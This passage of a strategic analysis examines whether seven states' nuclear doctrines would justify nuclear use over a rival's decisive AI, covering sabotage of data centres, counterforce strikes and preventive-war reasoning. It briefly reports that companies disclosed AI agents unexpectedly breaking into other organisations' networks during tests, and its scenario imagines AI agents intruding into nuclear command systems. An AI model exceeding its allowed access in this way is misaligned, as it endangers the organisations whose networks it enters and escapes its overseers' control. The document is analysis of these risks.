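The *Caroline* test, the middle reading of Article 51 and Russia's conditions all concern the use of the weapon. The case for bombing Osirak and Iran depended mainly on the first two moments. Even North Korea's law, which lets Kim decide that an attack is imminent, refers to an attack, not the completion of a weapon.

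Counting A's last good chance to attack as imminence would defeat the purpose of requiring imminence. A could lawfully bomb B because it would lose the chance later, without any evidence that B meant to attack. B would have the same right if A had a similar programme, so two states in an arms race could each lawfully attack the other at the same time. Using the completion date instead would cause a similar problem, because almost every major weapon endangers some state from the day it enters service.

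But waiting for evidence of use could be fatal for A. If B's weapon works in minutes and requires no visible preparation, A may not detect an attack until it is over. This is the best argument for allowing prevention, and it is strongest for a state whose nuclear forces can all be found by B. A state with submarines that B cannot find can wait more safely.

Attacks usually involve preparation, even when the weapon is fast. B would have to expect retaliation from any forces it missed, so it might disperse its leaders, put its forces on alert, interfere with A's warning systems or issue an ultimatum. Any of these would give A some evidence of B's intentions. If none of them had happened, A's leader would be acting on a guess about what B might do with its new strength, which would be prevention even if he called it pre-emption.

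## Would a rival's decisive AI capability meet any declared threshold?

Most declared nuclear thresholds require an attack, so a state that built a decisive AI capability but did nothing hostile with it would not meet them. Using AI to disable a rival's nuclear command system would meet the thresholds of three states. Bombing a rival's AI data centres comes closer to a declared threshold than building a powerful AI does.

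### No doctrine names AI

Russia, Pakistan, North Korea, France, the United States, Britain and China have all described when they would or would not use nuclear weapons, and none of them lists AI as a reason to use them. The Foreign Ministry's text of Russia's 2024 nuclear policy does not mention AI, even in its list of ten risks, which includes lasers and unmanned combat vehicles.

Britain's declared policy comes closest to covering a rival's decisive AI capability. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) refers to "emerging technologies", but only as a reason to review Britain's promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. A separate paragraph sets the condition for using nuclear weapons, and it doesn't mention any technology.

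No leader who can order a launch is known to have threatened nuclear use over a rival's AI either. This finding is less certain than the one about doctrines, because leaders make many speeches and their war plans are secret.

Official statements about AI and nuclear weapons are mostly about who decides on a launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch, but says governments have not agreed on definitions or means of enforcement. Perry World House notes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself but have made no formal commitments. Mokry's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025) reports that China's arms control white paper of November 2025 treats AI as a subject for international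 rules.

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons limits how a state decides to use them, but not its reasons for using them. A president could keep the promise and still personally order a nuclear strike because of a rival's AI.

### Five situations

Since no doctrine mentions AI, the only way to answer the question is to apply the general wording to particular cases:

- **A. Breakthrough.** Credible reports say that a rival is weeks from a decisive AI capability. The rival has done nothing hostile.
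- **B. Break-in.** The rival's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, break into the state's nuclear command systems and disable part of them.
- **C. Tracking.** The rival uses AI to find the state's submarines and mobile missiles, and builds up non-nuclear weapons that could destroy them. It has not fired any.
- **D. Coercion.** The rival uses its AI-based economic and technical superiority to force concessions, without using weapons.
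- **E. Data centres.** The rival attacks the state's own AI data centres with conventional weapons to stop its project.

In the table, "met" means that a doctrine's wording covers the situation, so a leader could cite it to justify using nuclear weapons. It does not mean that the leader would have to use them or would want to.

| State | A. Breakthrough | B. Break-in | C. Tracking | D. Coercion | E. Data centres |
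|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Not met: paragraph 19 requires a hostile act | Met: 19(c), nuclear infrastructure | Not met: partly a risk under 15(b) | Not met: 19(d) requires conventional weapons | Arguable: 19(a), (d) or (e) |
| Pakistan | Not met: no such case on Kidwai's list | Arguable: "very existence" of the state | Not met: no such case on Kidwai's list | Arguable: Kidwai's third and fourth cases | Not met: no such case on Kidwai's list |
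| North Korea | Arguable: fifth condition, catastrophic crisis | Met: second condition and Article 3 | Arguable: second and third conditions, if an attack seems imminent | Arguable: fifth condition | Arguable: third condition, strategic targets |
| France | Arguable: vital interests | Arguable: vital interests | Arguable: vital interests | Arguable: vital interests, "blackmail" | Arguable: vital interests |
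| United States | Not met: 2018 review describes attacks | Met: 2018 review, attacks on nuclear command | Not met: 2018 review describes attacks | Not met: 2018 review describes attacks | Arguable: 2018 review, attacks on infrastructure |
| Britain | Not met: "extreme circumstances of self-defence" | Arguable: same clause | Not met: same clause | Not met: same clause | Arguable: same clause |
| China | Not met: no-first-use pledge | Not met: same pledge | Not met: same pledge | Not met: same pledge | Not met: same pledge |

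India's answers would match China's, because its only exception is for chemical and biological attacks.

The break-in is the only situation that clearly meets any state's declared threshold. One could argue that the attack on data centres meets the thresholds of five states, that the economic coercion made possible by the breakthrough meets those of three, and that the breakthrough itself meets those of only two.

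### A breakthrough that nobody has used

Situation A fails at the second of the six questions, on what kind of act triggers the threshold, because the rival has not acted. It therefore doesn't meet the Russian, American or British threshold, however grave the danger might become.

The American case is less clear than the table suggests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the 2018 review allows nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", when American or allied vital interests need defending. Attacks are one example of such circumstances, so a lawyer could try to argue that a rival's breakthrough is another. But in the same review, the Pentagon's main response to technological breakthroughs was to adapt American forces.

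For France and North Korea, the answer depends mostly on the sixth question, who judges. The French defence ministry refers to a "threat of aggression" against vital interests, and a president could decide that the new capability was such a threat. Macron has promised never to hesitate over decisions "essential to protect our vital interests" (To Vima, *Macron Orders Nuclear Warhead Increase, Launches EU Deterrence Plan*, 2026). He has also ruled out any shared assessment of risk with France's partners (Barone, *More warheads, less transparency*, 2026), so Germany or Poland would have no formal way to correct a French president who exaggerated the danger. Even so, the argument for treating the capability as a threat is weak, because France limits nuclear use to extreme circumstances of self-defence and the rival has done nothing to defend against.

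Kim Jong Un could claim that an American breakthrough was a catastrophic crisis for the state's existence, which is the fifth condition for nuclear use in North Korea's law. APLN describes the law's five conditions as covering almost every thinkable nuclear, non-nuclear and political crisis. But read literally, the fifth condition requires a crisis that already exists, and a machine due to be finished in three weeks is only a potential one. Three of the other conditions allow nuclear use when an attack is judged to be near, so Kim might instead decide that one was. He would then be treating the completion of a system as if it were a plan to use it.

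Reports of a breakthrough might also be wrong. Russia requires "reliable data" on a missile launch before treating it as possible grounds for nuclear use, but no government has published a standard of evidence for an AI breakthrough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could study the same laboratory and disagree about whether its work was decisive.

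Officials may act on bad intelligence before anyone checks it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship by force. The abilities of an unreleased AI would be much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

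### AI agents in the command system

Situation B fits explicit clauses that several states wrote to protect their ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the weapons are hard to hack because they use old technology and are not connected to networks. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. Russia's condition (c) describes this kind of infrastructure, and the Pentagon named nuclear command among its examples in 2018. The 2022 American review gives no examples, so it is only arguable that situation B would qualify under it.

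North Korea's wording also supports including cyberattacks. As NIDS quotes the conditions, the second covers any "nuclear or non-nuclear attack" on the leadership or nuclear command, while the third requires a "fatal military attack" on strategic targets. A cyberattack fits the second more easily because it omits the word "military".

The answer would be less clear if the agents only read messages. Spying hardly counts as "affecting" Russia's infrastructure, and it is not a "significant" attack on the United States. But an intruder who can read a command network may also be able to shut it down, and the owner may not know which the intruder intends. Under North Korea's law, Kim could treat the access as a sign that an attack was near.

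It may also be unclear who is responsible. Russia's condition (c) requires "actions by an adversary", and paragraph 9 describes potential adversaries as states and alliances. AI agents can break into a network without any government ordering it. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software unexpectedly broke into other organisations' networks during internal tests. If an American company's agent got into a Russian command network this way, Washington could truthfully deny ordering it, but Moscow would have little reason to believe the denial.

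SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes three kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state did not expect its actions to have that effect, and accidental when it results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. The stray agent would cause accidental escalation, but a nuclear response to it would be deliberate.

North Korea's law leaves the least time to investigate, because Article 3 orders an automatic launch once an attack endangers the command system. If a break-in to that system also cut Kim off from his officers, people to whom he had delegated authority might have to judge what had happened.

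Goldstein and Salib think governments afraid of AI might give launch authority to more people or build systems that launch automatically. They warn these steps would make an accidental or rogue launch much more likely. North Korea has already provided for delegating launch authority and for an automatic response.

Pakistan's list does not include nuclear command. Its leaders would have to argue that losing control of their weapons threatened the country's existence. That argument would be plausible during a war with India but much less so in peacetime. In Britain, the prime minister would have to decide whether the break-in amounted to an extreme circumstance of self-defence.

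### Finding the submarines

Situation C may be the most dangerous of the five for a state's survival, but it meets very few thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that can locate every nuclear submarine, creating a "transparent ocean", and pinpoint mobile missile launchers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could undermine the defender's ability to retaliate. He writes that a successful first strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

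But tracking a submarine is not an attack on it. Russia's list of ten risks includes a rival's precision, hypersonic and unmanned weapons, so the build-up in situation C would count as a risk. The tracking would not, because the list does not include finding Russian submarines or missile launchers.

Britain has the widest gap between the danger it would face from such a capability and what its declared policy covers. According to the UK government, Britain is the only recognised nuclear power with a single delivery system. It has four submarines and holds the one on patrol at several days' notice to fire. A rival that could follow that submarine could threaten Britain's whole second-strike capability. To justify using nuclear weapons in response, Britain would still have to claim self-defence before anyone had attacked. The government keeps "deliberate ambiguity" about when it might use nuclear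 weapons, so a prime minister who saw signs of an imminent attack would have more room to make that claim.

North Korea's threshold is easier to meet because it covers attacks that seem imminent. If the United States were using AI to track North Korean launchers while missiles and aircraft built up in South Korea, Kim could plausibly conclude that an attack was imminent.

This creates a timing problem for states that must wait for an attack. Russia's conditions (a) and (e) would permit nuclear use once missiles were on their way. If the rival had found nearly all of Russia's nuclear forces, the president might have only minutes to check whether the attack was real and launch those forces before they were destroyed.

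Situation C may never arise in full. Goldstein and Salib argue that physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to find or neutralise nuclear forces, even with superintelligent AI. China's declared answer is to make its forces harder to destroy. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by the State Council Information Office, says China is improving early warning, rapid response and survivability while keeping its no-first-use pledge.

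### Coercion without weapons

Situation D does not meet most states' thresholds because of the third question, the means used. Russia requires conventional weapons, and the American reviews require an attack. Pakistan's list is broader. Economic domination could count as strangulation, and a campaign of AI-written propaganda that set off riots could count as large-scale subversion, but only if India was responsible.

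Britain's stated purpose for its nuclear weapons is broader than its conditions for using them, so the two must be kept separate. The UK government would consider using the weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, although one of their stated purposes is to "prevent coercion", which seems to fit situation D well. If a rival forced Britain to accept a bad trade deal by threatening to withhold essential AI systems, that would be coercion, but it would fall far short of the conditions for nuclear use.

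Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory, as long as its nuclear deterrent worked, but would lose influence abroad. The winner could defeat the loser's partners in conventional wars where a nuclear threat would not be believable. For example, they say the United States probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

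They add that nuclear powers generally neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons in proxy wars. Russia's many threats since 2022 are a large exception, but no nuclear power has used the weapons in such a war. Their argument supports the "not met" answers for coercion. Even a severe loss of influence does not usually put a state's survival at stake. If the rival started threatening to invade, the case would no longer be situation D, and several thresholds would become relevant.

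### Bombing the data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which governments deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems too dangerous. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on AI developers, then moves to secret sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and conventional strikes on the same targets. The top rungs are attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

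*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that conventional strikes would probably be unnecessary, because sabotage is easier to carry out and to hide. But it also says that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, so strikes remain possible.

A conventional strike on a Russian data centre would satisfy most of the six questions. It is an act of aggression with conventional weapons, the harm has already happened, and the president judges whether it qualifies. The remaining doubt is whether it creates a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Losing one data centre probably would not, but the president might argue that the strike had ended Russia's only chance of catching up with a rival that was about to dominate it. On that argument, the strike would be the hostile act that situation A lacks, and the rival's AI lead would make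 it grave enough to count.

Whether an attack would meet Russia's conditions also depends on the weapon. A single ballistic missile would meet the literal wording of condition (a), whatever its target. Condition (e) names hypersonic weapons, but only as part of a "massive launch", so an attack on many data centres would come closer to meeting it than an attack on one. A cyberattack on the same data centres would meet neither condition. Most of Russia's nuclear conditions therefore begin to apply when an attacker moves up the ladder from cyberattacks to missiles.

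Under the United States' 2018 review, a data centre could count as infrastructure, though an attack on it would still have to be "significant". North Korea's third condition would apply if Kim considered the data centre an important strategic target and the attack was deadly enough. France and Britain would have to decide whether the attack was grave enough to affect vital interests or justify extreme self-defence. Pakistan's list covers the loss of territory and armed forces, and a few data centres would not count as either.

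Experience suggests that leaders would not respond to a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Russia did not use them after Ukraine damaged its strategic bombers, which matter more directly to its nuclear forces than a civilian data centre does. The Arms Control Association warns that attacks on nuclear-related sites by weapons with AI-enabled targeting could provoke nuclear retaliation. It says India launched such an attack in 2025, but Pakistan responded with conventional weapons.

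The risk would be greater if the data centre also served the armed forces. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association. An attacker might destroy a building to stop a training run without knowing that computers in it also processed warnings of missile attacks. For Russia and the United States, this would bring situation E much closer to situation B. In SIPRI's terms, the escalation would be inadvertent, because the attacker would have crossed a threshold without expecting to.

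Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people and be less likely to seem grave enough for a nuclear response. They also want governments to make their escalation ladders clear to one another. None of the seven states' declared thresholds mentions data centres, so an attacker would have to guess how close it was to provoking a nuclear response.

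### The leaders in AI and the states behind them

The United States and China lead in AI, so the most likely version of situation A is one of them watching the other get ahead. China's no-first-use pledge would rule out a nuclear response in all five situations if the United States were ahead. If China were ahead, the United States could cite a clause only after a break-in, though it could argue that one applied after an attack on its data centres.

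On paper, this means that the United States could bomb Chinese data centres without meeting any nuclear threshold, while China could not be sure that an attack on American data centres would stay below the American one. American planners would be unwise to rely on this difference. Adversaries have rarely believed no-first-use pledges when relations were bad, and the anonymous Chinese officials who claimed an exception for conventional attacks on nuclear forces might apply it to a data centre that served those forces.

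If the other four recognised nuclear powers accepted China's proposed no-first-use treaty and kept to it, none of the five situations would permit nuclear use among the treaty's members. The treaty would not affect North Korea or Pakistan.

Liang reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in August 2026 that neither country would be able to "absolutely dominate" because both have nuclear weapons. He was talking about nuclear forces rather than AI. If he is right, an AI lead could be very large without being decisive, and situation A would not arise between the two countries as long as both arsenals could survive an attack.

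Russia and North Korea have looser thresholds than China and are behind in AI, but an American breakthrough could frighten them as much as China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project could face sabotage if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk, so China's restraint would not be enough to protect it. Russia would still need a hostile act before it could cite its conditions for nuclear use. Paragraph 9 of its doctrine also directs nuclear deterrence at states that provide territory or resources for aggression. A country that hosted American data centres might therefore become a target of Russian deterrence if the United States used them to prepare an attack on Russia.

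France and Britain are American allies, so they are more likely to fear a Chinese or Russian breakthrough than an American one. Pakistan's list of thresholds would matter only if India gained the capability, perhaps by buying access to it.

North Korea is the hardest case because its law leaves the most to Kim Jong Un's judgement about an attack that may not have started. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Kim can probably learn less than Washington or Beijing about what is happening inside a foreign AI laboratory, so he would have to judge a report of an American breakthrough with very little evidence of his own.

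## Would leaders have reason to use nuclear weapons over a rival's AI lead?

Leaders probably wouldn't have reason to use nuclear weapons over a rival's AI lead unless they thought that waiting would be about as bad as a nuclear war. A doctrine can permit nuclear use without giving anyone a motive for it, and a leader who feared a rival's AI would have less drastic options, from spying to sabotage. Nuclear use is more likely to come at the end of a conflict that began with one of those options.

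### The logic of preventive war

A state that expects to become weaker than its rival may prefer to fight now. Suppose two states have a dispute over something worth 1 in total. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war today, the war would cost it c, and it expects to keep V if it waits. It attacks if:

p − c > V

If p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and V = 0.1, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.1, so the state attacks even though it is as likely to lose as to win.

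If the rival would retaliate with nuclear weapons, c might rise to 5, five times the value of the whole dispute. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, so the state waits. Even losing the entire stake would leave it with 0, which is far better than −4.5. A leader would therefore have reason to attack only if they expected waiting to lead to something about as bad as nuclear war.

The leader would also have to be very sure that waiting would end in the state's destruction. Suppose destruction is worth −5 and the alternative outcome of waiting is worth 0.1. If the chance of destruction is 90 per cent, waiting is worth 0.9 × −5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −4.49, which is still very slightly better than fighting, so the leader would need to be more than 90 per cent certain before a nuclear war looked preferable.

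RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply a fuller version of this logic to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their four variables, as listed in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), are the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The second and third correspond to p and c, and the others help determine V. Inevitability matters because a rival's strength is dangerous only if the rival would use it; Britain, for example, would presumably not fear for its survival if the United States built a decisive AI.

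### Who might think that waiting is that bad?

A dictator might have reason to use nuclear weapons over a rival's AI lead, because he may value his own survival far above his country's. If Kim Jong Un believed that an American AI would soon let the United States remove him, he might see little difference between waiting and a nuclear war. An elected president who expected a rival to dictate trade terms would not have that reason.

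In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" to mean the United States using a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think an adversary that expected trampling could risk nuclear war to prevent it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that the threat of mutual destruction no longer deters leaders, because they see losing sovereignty as worse. That claim is too sweeping, since Japan's leaders accepted foreign occupation in 1945 when the alternative was further destruction.

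Leaders would need strong evidence of a threat before using nuclear weapons over a rival's AI lead. Rendall and colleagues think states would be most likely to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States ran such a risk to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. But even with clear proof of an intelligence explosion, leaders would not know what the rival meant to do with the result. Military evidence would persuade them more, such as the rival repeatedly finding their submarines, building a huge missile defence or issuing an ultimatum.

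Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it, Rendall and colleagues think. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. He still estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence.

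Crisis exercises suggest that such beliefs affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after an AGI had been developed. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) mentions a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly went to war. Neither result is good evidence about nuclear use, because players do not have to live with the consequences.

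### Could AI take away a rival's ability to retaliate?

The heavy losses from war in the example depend on retaliation. If AI allowed one state to destroy or intercept nearly all of another's nuclear weapons, the stronger state would suffer much less damage if it attacked, and the weaker one would be much more afraid to wait.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes how a strike on a rival's nuclear forces might work. The attacker would do best to strike without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. The attacker would then have to shoot down the surviving missiles, perhaps a few dozen.

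That last step is far beyond present defences. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, and imagines adding about 100,000 in orbit. AI would make this affordable by automating most of the design work. Pimpale expects AI to be able to do this in the mid-2030s, and estimates that a country with a large enough lead would then need two to five years to break out. AI may be able to do it sooner, since coding agents already do much of the engineering work in AI development. Manufacturing and launching the interceptors would be harder to speed up, and no country could hide it.

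Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. They discuss the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A state that feared this could respond desperately, for example by hiding a stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threatening to set them all off at once, hoping the effect on the climate would deter everyone. Missile defences could not stop this because the warheads would never be launched.

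Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, one of them calls second-strike capability central to deterrence. As long as a state keeps it, a rival with a huge lead in AI can't fully impose its will. Rodriguez, summarizing the interview, accepts that AI could plausibly improve targeting, but says physics and countermeasures severely limit it.

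Fearon gives more detailed reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. An attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions, and it would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command systems from other networks and find new ways to deliver warheads. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, argues that these measures only buy time, because a state without comparable AI could not improve its forces fast enough.

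*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a first strike as worthwhile for the attacker if the chance of disarming the enemy, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the loss from launching the strike plus the expected damage from retaliation. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the loss from launching the strike is 0.2, and the damage from retaliation would be 5. At a 95 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.45, so the strike is worthwhile. The break-even chance of success is about 87 per cent, and it rises to about 98 per cent if the damage from retaliation would be 50.

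So AI would not have to make a first strike perfect, but a leader would have to be extremely confident in an untried plan. The sceptics have the better argument about large arsenals such as Russia's and America's, but their argument is weaker for North Korea, which has far fewer weapons.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion about the AGI race. Waiting keeps a state alive in a nuclear standoff but gives it no protection in the model's AGI race, because whoever comes second loses everything. That result depends on the assumption that AGI brings absolute domination in every field, including over nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes.

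Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. But a Russian president who struck the United States for that reason would provoke immediate retaliation to avoid a danger that might never come. He would have a much stronger motive if he also believed that an American attack was imminent.

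### Why the state in the lead may be more dangerous

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

A state that already has AGI may have more reason to attack than a rival without it, because it has a better chance of winning and may expect to suffer less. It also knows what the technology can do, while the lagging state would have to go to war based on a forecast. Goldstein and Salib likewise suggest that a country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals catch up.

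The historical precedent is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, although people were discussing the idea. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, a philosopher usually known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

A state with a monopoly on AGI would have little need to use nuclear weapons, because it could attack a rival's laboratories and data centres by other means. The state under attack would be more likely to use nuclear weapons. Even if a lagging state had no good reason to start a nuclear war over a rival's breakthrough, it might later come under attack and its command systems might start to fail. Several doctrines would then permit a nuclear response.

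Taiwan makes this more plausible, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Once American and Chinese forces were fighting, a strike on a data centre would seem a much smaller step than in peacetime.

### Sabotage before nuclear weapons

According to the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), frightened states would turn to sabotage long before they considered nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival would have reason to sabotage a project because its owner might either succeed and dominate everyone or lose control of the AI.

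The preference for sabotage is consistent with the inequality. Suppose a cyberattack has only a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project, but the expected harm to the attacker is 0.05 because the rival may not know who did it. The cyberattack is then worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, compared with 0.1 for waiting. If the expected harm from a nuclear attack were 5, the attack would be worth far less than waiting, even if it were certain to work.

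Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of AI advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most ways but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too. Only a strategic monopoly comes close to the extreme danger that could make nuclear war look preferable, and a rival might not be able to tell in advance which kind of advantage a new system would bring.

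Delaney breaks the theory into three claims about an American project and gives each a probability:

- China expects to be disempowered (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China attacks the project and delays it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage and threats would hold back American AI. The first two alone give a 42 per cent chance of a damaging Chinese attack of some kind. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they imply that the United States would not back down in 40 per cent of the cases where China attacks.

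Of the possible attacks Delaney lists, he considers two uses of nuclear weapons the least likely. One is a small nuclear strike on AI facilities. The other is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and power grids across much of the country. He thinks a few such explosions could set back AI development by years.

An electromagnetic pulse is the only nuclear option here that fits the purpose, because it could disable many data centres without destroying cities. It would still be extremely risky. American officers would see nuclear missiles approaching and could not know that the warheads would explode in space. The resulting blackout would cut off hospitals and water supplies, giving Washington strong reason to retaliate. China would also have to break its no-first-use pledge.

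The main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that nobody can see, or agree on, the point at which a project becomes intolerable, because AI improves gradually rather than in a single event like a nuclear explosion. Delaney notes that even the start of AI self-improvement is hard to pinpoint, and that the United States could expand its projects in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war.

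He replies that an unclear line can still deter. Russia, for example, is deterred from sending more aircraft into NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly which flight would be shot down. He adds that a state can show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate. Both replies work fairly well for cyberattacks, where a mistake is survivable, but badly for missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that someone is always left uninformed, so a single commander or company could carry on past a limit that the two governments thought they understood.

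### Bombing data centres, or riding it out

Some American analysts want the United States to prepare to launch attacks of its own. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. At an online event, Stokes said that the United States should start preparing for extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify such measures.

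That is a call to plan for strikes, not to carry them out. Stokes is also quoted as saying that bombing "would cross a major threshold" between the two countries, though Hotznplotzn, a commenter on an online forum, could not find the source of the quotation. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless. The Chinese government does not seem to have responded officially.

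Beijing may have taken notice despite its silence. Public discussion of such strikes could strengthen a belief that conflict is inevitable, one of the four variables in the RAND study. It would also give China a reason to move its AI projects underground, where American intelligence would find it harder to judge how dangerous they were.

RAND's alternative is to make an attack less rewarding. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Clark quotes a similar recommendation from the earlier RAND study, to disperse AI development across hardened data centres so that an attacker couldn't stop it by hitting a few. In the inequality, this lowers p. *Promoting Stability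 on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive attack and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

The drawback of resilience is that if hackers and conventional missiles can no longer stop a project, a desperate rival has only more extreme weapons left. Advocates of MAIM would rather keep data centres exposed, so that sabotage remains possible. RAND's approach is safer if most rivals are merely worried, because they will probably give up, but MAIM is safer if a rival is convinced that it faces destruction, because that rival can try sabotage before nuclear weapons.

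The Rideout strategy also assumes that a country can recover from falling behind. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a review on an anonymous blog, objects that if AI improves itself very quickly, riding out the transition may only postpone defeat. The objection is fair, but a nuclear attack would not solve the lagging state's problem either.

### What would an AI red line do?

A government could announce that it might use nuclear weapons if a rival built a certain kind of AI. Given the inequality, the threat would be hard to believe, and if the rival ignored it, the government would have to back down or start a nuclear war. The rival would also have a strong incentive to hide its progress.

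The line would also be hard to define. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines on AI that conducts its own research would work, even as ordinary regulation. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. A limit on the number of chips is concrete, for example, but a company with a better algorithm could stay below it and still build the dangerous system.

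A government could instead promise not to use nuclear weapons over a rival's AI progress alone. It would lose little, since few people would believe the threat anyway, and it could keep the right to respond to an attack on its nuclear forces or their command systems. Its response would then depend on a hostile act, which is easier to recognise than a level of AI capability. But the leading state might feel freer to race ahead or to use its lead for coercion. Russia, which is far behind in AI, might not want to give up even a doubtful threat.

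The leading state's promises probably matter more, because they affect what its rivals expect from waiting. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they present as an option worth weighing against others. Rivals wouldn't have to believe the promise completely. In the earlier example, a leader who put the chance of destruction at 95 per cent would choose war, but would wait if American promises lowered that estimate to 80 per cent.

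Even partial trust would be hard to earn. A penalty that restrains the United States today might not restrain a country that dominated the world, and a later president might not share the intentions of the president who made the promise. Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would be harder to reverse, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses using mechanisms built into AI hardware to guarantee that a state's AI development would not undermine others' nuclear deterrents.

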